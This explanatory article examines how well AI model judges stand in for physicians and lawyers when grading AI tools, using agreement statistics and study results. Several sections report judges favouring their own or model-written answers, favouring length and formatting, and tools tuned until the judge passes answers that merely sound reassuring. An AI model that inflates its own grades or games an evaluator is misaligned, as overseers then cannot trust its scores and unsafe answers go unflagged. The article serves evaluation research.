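# Model judges as stand-ins for human experts: how far they can validate AI tools in professional work

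## From patient results to experts to model judges

A model judge is an AI model that grades the output of an AI tool. Developers and hospitals use model judges because qualified graders, such as physicians or lawyers, are expensive and have other work. The practice is often called "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models (LLMs) that do the grading. Whether a judge's verdict can stand in for an expert's depends on the task, how the judge grades, and how far the expert's own verdict can be trusted.

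The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has a chat assistant called AIVA that answers patients' questions about surgery, such as when to stop eating, how to handle medication and which symptoms to expect. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could tell the good answers from the bad. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then received the same exchange in a single prompt, together with the clinic's approved guidance and the physicians' decision rules. AIVA runs on the same model, so the model was grading its own answers.

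The judge chose the same category as the physicians, out of four, in 93.1% of exchanges. On the simpler question of whether AIVA had responded correctly, the physicians marked 357 responses incorrect, including incomplete answers and needless referrals to emergency services as well as wrong advice. The judge accepted 35 of these and rejected 50 responses that the physicians had accepted. These errors largely cancelled out, so AIVA's accuracy was 72.2% by the physicians' count and 71.1% by the judge's. A hospital that wants a monthly accuracy figure could accept that difference, but one that relied on the judge to stop incorrect responses before patients acted on them would miss about a tenth of them.

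### What each link can lose

All of these figures compare the judge with physicians. They do not measure how the 112 patients fared afterwards, which is what a hospital ultimately cares about. The judge's verdict is the last in a chain of proxies, which are measures used in place of ones that are harder to obtain. An expert's opinion stands in for the result for the patient or, in legal work, for the client, such as whether a claim succeeds or a contract holds up. A panel's label stands in for expert opinion, and the judge's verdict stands in for the label.

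A physician who rates an AI answer is predicting what would happen if the patient followed it, usually without having met the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) was unusual in using raters who had met the patients. Community health workers in Nigeria drafted care plans, then revised them after feedback from a model. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, and only then rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. Most evaluations don't have raters who examine the patients, and even these physicians were giving an opinion, which only a trial that follows patients can check.

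A panel label also loses information by reducing the reviewers' opinions to a category. Under Mayo's scheme, "false negative" covers both an answer that omits a detail and one that fails to send a patient with an emergency to hospital. Once the reviewers have reached consensus, the label doesn't show whether they agreed at once or argued first. Reviewers at another hospital might have labeled the same exchange differently.

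The judge then adds its own errors, some of which may repeat the tool's. If a gap in a model's training leads the tool to give a wrong answer about a drug, a judge built on the same model may miss the error because of the same gap. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated errors. They also present their result as a validation of one complete set-up, with its particular model, prompt and evidence, so the result may not hold if any of these changes.

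The losses do not simply add up. In an invented example, a panel's yes-or-no verdicts match the patients' eventual results in 80 cases out of 100, and a judge matches the panel in 93. The judge could then match the results in anywhere from 73 to 87 cases, depending on whether its seven disagreements with the panel fall where the panel was right or where it was wrong. A study that compares the judge only with the panel cannot measure how often either one matches the results.

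### Why evaluators use judges, and how the judges grade

The main argument for model judges is that they save time and money. At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, physicians needed about ten minutes to check one AI-written summary of a patient's records, so the summary saved them little time. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* that a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini did the same grading in 22 seconds for about 5 cents. UW Health now uses the method to vet summarization tools before clinicians get them and to monitor the summaries afterwards, according to WisBusiness's *UW Health* (2026). Human review is hardest to sustain for monitoring, which has to continue because a model's output varies from one run to the next and may not stay safe.

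Judges grade in several ways. In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one text a number, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. In pass-or-fail grading, it assigns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". In rubric grading, it applies a written list of criteria, often with points for each. UW Health's rubric has nine items, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from stigmatizing language. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports the rubric's trial with physician raters, which took place before any model applied it. Evaluators can combine these forms and add a reference answer for the judge to check against.

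The form of a verdict limits the conclusions it can support. A pairwise comparison can show that one tool gives better answers than another, but not that either is safe to use. The form also determines how to test the judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 health care studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that evaluators commonly use chance-corrected agreement for categories and ordered ratings, and correlation for continuous scores.

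### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same work agree. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated use of a score. Random error lowers reliability, while systematic error can ruin validity without affecting reliability. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which proposes practices for documenting model judges, defines a measurement as valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to the concept it is meant to assess. Because validity depends on how a score is used, the Mayo judge could be valid for tracking AIVA's accuracy from month to month but invalid for releasing answers that no physician has read.

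A model judge can be consistent and still wrong, for example by passing every answer. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this. Five model judges and six clinicians rated answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers on eleven criteria, including the potential for demographic bias. On that criterion, virtually all the judges gave a perfect score to every one of roughly 3,000 answers, while the clinicians disagreed among themselves about how much bias there was. Across all eleven criteria, judges that graded the same answers three times agreed with themselves at 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement with the clinicians averaged 0.22.

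Adding more judges does not necessarily help. The Rwandan study's judges agreed with one another more than the clinicians did (0.53 against 0.32), but their agreement with the clinicians was only 0.22. Legal work shows a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three model judges from different companies ranked the experimental settings in the same order, yet the best of them had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human annotators' scores. The judges' agreement with one another reflected a pattern common to the models. The same judges matched the annotators on 96–98% of simpler labels that recorded only whether something occurred, so the failure was specific to graded judgments of quality.

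Researchers still often report self-consistency, perhaps because measuring it requires no experts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) found that research on model judges had examined test–retest reliability extensively but had paid limited attention to whether the scores measure the intended concept. Much of the apparent support is what psychologists call face validity, meaning that the output looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. Test–retest figures can also mislead, because a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two with test–retest reliability of 0.95 or more that also favored answers for their position in the pair. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more consistent of two small judges repeated its exact scores 97.3% of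 the time, compared with 92.3% for the other, but tracked human ratings less well.

### Counting agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how good any judge is when problems are rare. Suppose experts review 100 answers from a medical AI tool and find 90 acceptable and 10 unsafe. The judge flags 5 answers, 3 of which are among the 10 the experts found unsafe.

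| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: acceptable | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Experts: unsafe | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Judge and experts agree on 88 + 3 = 91 answers, or 91%. Seven of the ten unsafe answers pass.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

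Here the experts accept 90% of answers and the judge passes 95%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would accept an answer 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time and both would reject it 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 86%. Observed agreement is 91%, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. On a widely used verbal scale, 0.21–0.40 counts as "fair", 0.41–0.60 as "moderate", 0.61–0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". "Fair" is probably too generous a label for a hospital safety check that misses seven dangers in ten.

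Kappa also has a known weakness. When one category is rare, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply even though the raters agree on nearly everything. The statistician Kilem Gwet devised a coefficient, AC1, that is more stable in this situation. For two categories, it sets chance agreement at 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two raters put in one of the categories. In the example, q is 7.5% for "unsafe", so chance agreement is about 14% and AC1 is about 0.90. Kappa is 0.36 for the same 100 answers because it defines chance agreement differently. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales and gives partial credit for near misses.

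It helps to put a useless judge beside the first one, a judge that passes all 100 answers without reading them.

| | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 91% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Unsafe answers caught | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Kappa distinguishes the two judges, while percent agreement and Gwet's coefficient barely do. But the bottom row matters most for safety work, and no single coefficient replaces it. Evaluators usually report it as specificity, the share of unacceptable answers that the judge labels correctly, alongside sensitivity, the same share for acceptable answers. The judge in the example has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 30%. The Mayo judge had a far better balance, at 94.6% and 90.2%, which its kappa of 0.852 across the four categories also reflects.

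Scores on a scale need a different measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the works, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Ignoring constant differences in strictness can raise the ICC considerably. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark that grades with a jury of models, rescales each rater's scores to a common average and spread before computing the ICC, so a jury that was uniformly too generous would not lower it. Comparing averages or medians, which are steadier than single ratings, can also raise the ICC considerably. Croxford and colleagues compared the median score of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge and obtained an ICC of 0.818. The same judge scored 0.826 on Gwet's AC2 and 0.677 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure.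 Because coefficients can differ this much for the same judge, readers cannot safely compare one study's figure with a different coefficient from another study.

Ordinary correlation hides leniency or harshness in the same way. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that always scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa was only 0.45. Such a judge might be good enough for ranking tools, but with a fixed pass mark it would fail work that experts accept.

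### Experts against experts

How high a coefficient should be depends on how well people do the same task, so researchers usually compare it with expert–expert agreement, which is how often qualified experts agree with each other on the same items. In the study by Han and colleagues, human annotators who compared answers with a known correct answer reached an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. The clinicians in the Rwandan study reached 0.32. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 against the humans would agree with them much less than they agree with each other in the first study, but more in the second.

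Using agreement between experts as the standard keeps evaluators from demanding more of a judge than a human expert could deliver, but it is easy to misuse. A panel's consensus cancels out some of its members' individual errors, so a judge may agree with the consensus more often than two experts agree with each other without being better than either of them. The fair comparison tests the judge and a single expert against the same remaining experts. Where experts agree poorly, as with a kappa of 0.32, matching their agreement is an easy standard to meet, because it is unclear whose verdict the judge should reproduce.

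### The 2023 chat result

Much of the confidence in model judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, role-play, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six chat models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, and several model judges compared the answers in pairs. Leaving out ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of votes on the first turn, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The headline figure of "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans, excludes ties.

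Norman and colleagues revisited this benchmark in 2026 with newer judges and calculated that 85% agreement on it corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of the drop. Without ties, two random raters would agree half the time, which turns 85% into a chance-corrected 0.70. The rest of the drop seems to come from ties, which the 85% leaves out. With three possible verdicts, random raters would agree 33% of the time, so GPT-4's 66% agreement with the human raters becomes 0.49, and the humans' agreement with one another becomes about 0.45. The 2023 finding therefore still holds for chat. GPT-4 agreed with these raters about as well as they agreed among themselves, though neither level of agreement was very high.

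Professional work needs a different kind of evaluation. The raters in 2023 said which answer they preferred, which graduate students can do for a travel blog post. They had no license in the subject at hand, and the study did not test whether acting on an answer would hurt anyone. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had emphasized helpfulness, largely neglected safety, and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. An answer that is relevant and well written but wrong about a dose may still win such a verdict.

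The pairs were also easier to judge than those a hospital or law firm would face. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. A buyer choosing between two serious clinical products is comparing closely matched models, so the 70% figure is the relevant one, if it applies to clinical work at all.

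In at least one clinical setting, model judges did not agree with experts. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers to questions that clinicians had asked in practice, and leading models then made the same comparisons from the same material. GPT-5.5's rank correlation with the specialists averaged −0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1, partly because it favored its own answers. A jury of several models averaged −0.07, which is almost no correlation. These judges had no examples of good grading, whereas the Mayo judge's prompt included examples, the physicians' decision rules and the clinic's guidance, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of model-written second opinions, keeps physicians as the primary reference and recommends testing a judge against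 their ratings separately for each criterion.

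## How a model judge reaches a verdict and where it errs

To grade an answer, a program puts the question, the tool's answer, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer into a prompt, sends it to the judge model, and converts the reply into a score. The judge usually has no other information about the case, so a fact missing from the prompt, such as a patient's kidney function, does not affect the verdict.

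### One grading run

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a hospital's chat assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. Together the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist writes four criteria for a good reply:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless the prescriber agrees | +5 |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +3 |
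| Names a suitable alternative, such as acetaminophen | +2 |
| Says that a small dose of ibuprofen is harmless | −4 |

The assistant tells the patient to ask the clinic before taking ibuprofen, suggests acetaminophen, and adds that one ibuprofen tablet won't hurt in the meantime. The program sends the judge the question, the reply and one criterion at a time, and asks for "true" or "false". The correct verdicts are true, false, true and true, which gives 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of a possible 10, or 30%. If the judge overlooks the remark about the single tablet, the score rises to 70%. When a criterion deducts points for a danger, a careless judge can inflate the tool's score by missing it.

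*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reproduces prompts of this kind. The judge must answer "true" only if the reply meets every part of the criterion, and must return the verdict in a fixed, machine-readable format. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria. The judge there does not receive the points each criterion is worth, so it can't distinguish a criterion that decides the patient's safety from one about tone.

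In the study by Han and colleagues, the judge gave two verdicts on each answer, with the answer and the reference in a different order each time. Each verdict was 0, 2 or 4, and the program divided both by four and averaged them, so a 4 and a 2 gave 0.75. For pairwise comparisons, a careful evaluator also gets two verdicts, reversing the order of the answers for the second, and counts a win only if the verdicts agree. A typical pairwise prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and to explain its choice before stating it, but evaluators still have to test whether the judge complies.

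### The German audit

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough test of these formats on clinical text so far. It tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four sets of German documents from University Hospital Essen, all of which experts had already rated. The table gives agreement as Gwet's coefficient, first among the experts and then between the judges and the experts.

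| Texts | Judge's task | Experts with one another | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score each on seven criteria | 0.96 | 0.62–0.87 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score each on eight criteria, plus two yes-or-no questions | 0.80 on the scores | 0.69–0.86 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | Pick the better on five criteria, or declare a tie | 0.78 | 0.20–0.50 |
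| 710 passages from letters to cancer patients | Flag errors | 0.89 | 0.52–0.88 |

Each model was given three prompts. One contained only the criteria, as the human raters had seen them. A second added the rulebook used to train the raters, and a third added examples of good grading. A fourth set-up took the majority vote of three models. Every judgment was run three times.

The coefficients for the scoring tasks look respectable even where the judges' errors were large. On the report summaries, every judge's average error was larger than the human benchmark of 0.53 points on a five-point scale. For succinctness, the judges missed the experts' median by 1.05 to 1.40 points, yet every judge's coefficient was above 0.9. This is because Gwet's AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights that Pakull and colleagues chose, a miss of one point on a five-point scale still counts as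 about 94% agreement. The judges did better on the nursing summaries, where most were about as close to the panel as the human benchmark.

The judges varied most in how well they detected errors. The best judge found 90% of the serious errors in the patient letters, partly by flagging many harmless passages as well. MedGemma, the only one of the six models with extra medical training, found the fewest, at 13%.

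The judges were consistently weak at pairwise comparisons. Reversing the order of the two discharge summaries changed their verdicts on 17% to 34% of items. Every judge was less accurate when the clinician's summary came second. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell only from 50% to 48%.

Pakull and colleagues also conclude that all six judges preferred model-written text, because verdicts flipped toward the model's summary far more often than toward the clinician's. But a judge whose verdict flips when the two summaries swap places is choosing by position. Since accuracy dropped when the clinician's summary came second, a habit of choosing the first text would produce the same flips. The overall choices are better evidence of a preference for model-written text. The experts preferred the clinician's summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%,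 with ties in the rest. The best-aligned judge chose the model's summary in 33.7% and never declared a tie.

Adding the rulebook made every model's scores worse. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override the meaning a model already attaches to words like "thorough", whereas examples refine it. Examples improved pairwise accuracy for all six models, by up to 14.2 points, but in error detection they raised one model's rate by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. No prompt helped any model in all three formats, and the jury of three brought no measurable gain.

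To see what would change if the hospital replaced its experts with a model judge, Pakull and colleagues compared the verdicts of the best-aligned judge for each format with the panel's. The judge put 57.2% of the scores in a different category, named a different winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons, and missed 10% of the errors that the oncologists had marked as major or critical. The samples were small, and the plausible range runs from 27% to 58% for the changed winners and from 5% to 18% for the missed errors. The 57.2% figure also sounds worse than it is, because a 4 in place of a 5 counts as a change, and individual experts depart from their panel's median too. The direction of the changes is more worrying. On the report summaries, the judge overrated accuracy much more often than it underrated it, by a net 64% of items, and on the nursing summaries it underrated thoroughness by a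 net 69%.

When scoring single texts, the judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. Part of this comes from the measure, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores. If four experts all give a summary a 5 and the judge gives it a 4, the scores do not overlap. If the experts give 3, 4, 4 and 5, a 4 falls within their range. A judge that keeps to middling scores will therefore look worst on the clearest cases, and Pakull and colleagues think their judges did this. The judges' errors were, on average, slightly smaller when the experts agreed more. But a clinician is also least likely to double-check the judge on clear cases. In pairwise comparisons, the judges rarely declared a tie, so they diverged most from the experts where the experts were split.

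The audit left out closed frontier models such as GPT and Claude because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The six models it tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and stronger judges correlated more closely with them, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts' correlation with one another was 0.57. Judging research ideas is a different task from judging discharge summaries, however, so the German figures still stand for judges that a European hospital can run on its own machines. The audit also used different texts for each format, so the discharge summaries themselves may partly explain the poor pairwise results.

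### Missing knowledge and the help of a reference answer

A model that lacks the knowledge to check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked three specialist physicians to rate the accuracy of answers about a group of rare lymphatic diseases, then had six models rate the same answers. GPT-4, the best of the six models, sometimes gave high marks to well-organized answers that were wrong about how a disease is inherited. It also marked down cautious or clumsy wording that the physicians accepted.

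A reference answer helps a model judge agree with physicians, especially when the judge is weak. With one, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1-14B's scores and the physicians' scores rose from 0.18 to 0.51. GPT-4's correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.76, and Qwen3-32B's did not improve. The reference answers came from GPT-4 itself, whose answers the physicians had rated an average of 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy.

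If a question has a single correct answer, a model judge given that answer only has to check whether a response matches it, which models do very well. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5 mini was given the correct answers and graded responses to questions about medical images. Its verdicts agreed with a simple text match on 97.9% of 128,613 closed questions, and with a human reader on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers. That reader was one of the researchers and not a clinician, so the test shows that the judge can recognize the same answer in different words, but it shows little about the judge's medical judgment.

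Open-ended questions are harder for a model to grade. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gave the model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and six medical experts the same reference answers and found a kappa of 0.649 between the judge and the experts. The experts looked for errors that mattered clinically, while the judge relied more on overlap with the reference wording and often missed errors of context.

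Knowing a field includes knowing its shorthand. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 interview excerpts on which GPT-5.4 and human raters disagreed most. In 19 of them, the speaker used unexplained language from a particular culture or job, such as a Marine's "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). In law, too, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grading of a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber diverged substantially from the examiners'.

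### A preference for model text

Some judges give higher scores to their own answers, and many seem to give higher scores to text that reads like a model's. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest clinical example. A bot built on GPT-4 drafted replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, and the patients' care team had already answered the same messages. Clinicians who did not know the source of each reply rated the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher only for empathy.

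Models from three companies, all dating from 2024, then graded the same replies with the same rubric. Out of 20 points, GPT-4o gave the bot 17.7 and the care team 15.8 on average, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them 15.1 and 13.1, and Meta's Llama 3.1 gave them 15.5 and 13.6. Hao and colleagues write that all the judges favored the bot on every criterion, but their printed averages for GPT-4, the bot's own model, favor the care team (17.7 for the bot and 19.5 for the care team). Length can't explain the preference for the bot, since its replies averaged 135 words and the care team's 132. Plain language can't explain it either, because the care team's replies were easier to read on all six readability scales. Self-recognition can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three judges that clearly favored the bot came from companies that had no part in building it.

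*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for self-preference in the narrow sense. Eight models answered 620 questions that clinicians had asked in practice, and each model then ranked all eight answers, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. To separate bias from quality, the researchers took each answer and subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

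Hiding the models' names did not reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers, which was 0.09 places smaller when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names. The rubric did not cause the bias either, because it was 1.26 places without one. How an evaluator measures the bias matters more. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but still ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other judges also considered them the best. No physician has yet checked the rankings, so a judge may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong.

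Code avoids that uncertainty, because a program can establish whether an answer passes. Pombal and colleagues turned software tests into yes-or-no criteria and counted how often each judge passed code that had failed. GPT-5 was correct in 97% of its verdicts, but it made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, so Qwen3 showed no self-preference. On HealthBench, where the majority vote of five judges served as the truth, self-preference added four to five points out of 100 to the score GPT-5 gave itself and eleven points to the score the smallest Gemma model gave itself. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to the bias.

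In contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges' apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences between the texts. Before this adjustment, three of the ten judges (Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) scored their own texts clearly higher than other models' texts, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs clearly lower. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the self-preference of capable models is deserved because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly on items that the judge itself had answered badly, which links it to missing knowledge.

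Self-preference seems real, but it varies with the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. The safest course is to keep a model from grading its own family's work, or at least to check the result with a judge from another family.

### Length, formatting and order

Longer answers tend to get better grades. In the rankings by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after allowing for the model that wrote it. That could be fair, since a longer answer may contain more useful material. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers unfairly got high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

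Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from content by padding answers to almost three times their length. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o was neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases. In the rare-disease study, length and score were only weakly correlated, with a correlation of at most 0.16 for the judges and 0.17 for the physicians.

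Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred content with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A vendor could probably raise its tool's score by adding bullet points.

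Soumik also reports that order bias has become negligible, at 0.04 or less, which seems to contradict the German audit. But the two studies used different models and different tests. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. The judges in the German audit chose between two different summaries that were hard to compare, and they rarely used the tie option. An evaluator comparing similar tools should therefore still run each comparison in both orders.

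### Wording and repeat runs

Strong judges seem fairly robust to prompt wording. Zhao and colleagues tried four prompts, from a bare request for a score to a definition of accuracy with a full scoring guide. When the models had a reference answer, the correlation between their scores and the physicians' stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 for GPT-4 and GPT-4o but varied more for the open models. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters fell somewhat when the researchers reworded the prompts but remained strong.

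Averages can hide an unstable verdict on a single item. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade every answer 50 times, and its scores barely changed. One exception was an answer about whether a rare disease is hereditary, which the physicians had given a 5. GPT-4o gave it a 5 in 52% of the runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%. A single run would have had about a one-in-three chance of grading a correct answer as completely wrong.

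### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | Agreement with people up 7.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 | Soumik |
| Reasoning, a rubric and both orders together | Up 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear gain for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Soumik |
| Reference answer | Correlation with physicians up by as much as 0.32, with no gain for one judge in six | Zhao and colleagues |
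| Examples of good grading | Pairwise accuracy up for all six judges, error detection up for some and down for others | Pakull and colleagues |
| Hiding the names of the models | No reduction in self-preference | Ansari and colleagues |

Soumik found these gains on general chat questions, using models from 2024 and 2025. Even the best combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash with all three measures, agreed with people on only 71% of comparisons. It cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost 15 times as much and did slightly worse, so improving the procedure can help more than using a larger model.

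Evidence is mixed on whether model judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues saw no such benefit from more reasoning effort on a test of simple instructions. In the German audit, with the rulebook in the prompt, a Qwen model that reasons before answering found 62% of the serious errors, while a related model that answers directly found 90%. However, the reasoning model raised fewer false alarms.

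Juries have a mixed record too. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference without removing it and left accuracy the same or higher. The gain came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* reports one of the best results for a jury. The median score of three judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' scores on 80 summaries, while a single expert's correlation with the other experts was 0.82. But the jury barely distinguished the four qualities it was meant to score. Its coherence score, for example, correlated with the experts' scores for fluency or relevance almost as strongly as with their scores for coherence. Such a jury could rank summaries by overall quality, but a developer couldn't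 use its scores to decide which of the four qualities to improve.

Juries of model judges may help less than expected on some tasks because voting can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as scoring model-written replies to the cancer patients higher.

### Why past agreement expires

An agreement study tests one judge on the answers a tool produced at one time. If the developer then uses the judge's score to improve the tool, the judge's mistakes affect how the answers change.

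Suppose experts find 20 bad answers among 100, and the judge catches 15 of them. It misses the other five because they sound reassuring. The developer then adjusts the tool until the judge passes nearly everything. The tool may have stopped giving bad answers, or it may have learned to make all of them sound reassuring. The judge's score is the same in both cases, and its earlier catch rate of three-quarters no longer applies. The developer can find out which happened only by having experts label the new answers.

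Pombal and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop when a model trains on its own verdicts. They expect self-preference to make it worse, though they did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which judges favored models trained on text from the judge. A developer can create the same problem without any training, by trying 30 prompts for the tool and keeping the one the judge rates highest.

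Agreement can also decline when nobody has tuned anything to the judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older models to train small judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer and stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers improved their accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The accuracy of general-purpose judges that work from a prompt may change differently over time, but the answers they grade are changing in the same way.

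Replacing the judge can matter even more. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, had two judges score four models' answers to 40 cases in blood-vessel surgery and related fields, using the same six criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 431 points out of 480, and GPT-4o gave it 273. Gemini had repeatedly answered the wrong case, which would presumably make those answers of little use to a surgeon. Claude still gave them credit for good reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost nothing. The intraclass correlation between the two judges was 0.153. The study was small and had no human scores, so it can't establish which judge was closer to how experts would score the answers.

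A hospital that switched from one of these judges to the other would have seen its tool's score change by 33 percentage points, even though the tool itself had not changed. Vendors regularly update and retire models, so a hospital that relies on a closed judge may be forced to switch. Before the old judge is retired, the hospital can have both judges grade the same recent answers and ask experts to label a sample of them. It can use those labels to check whether the new judge is better and to help correct the new judge's scores statistically.

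## How closely model judges match clinicians

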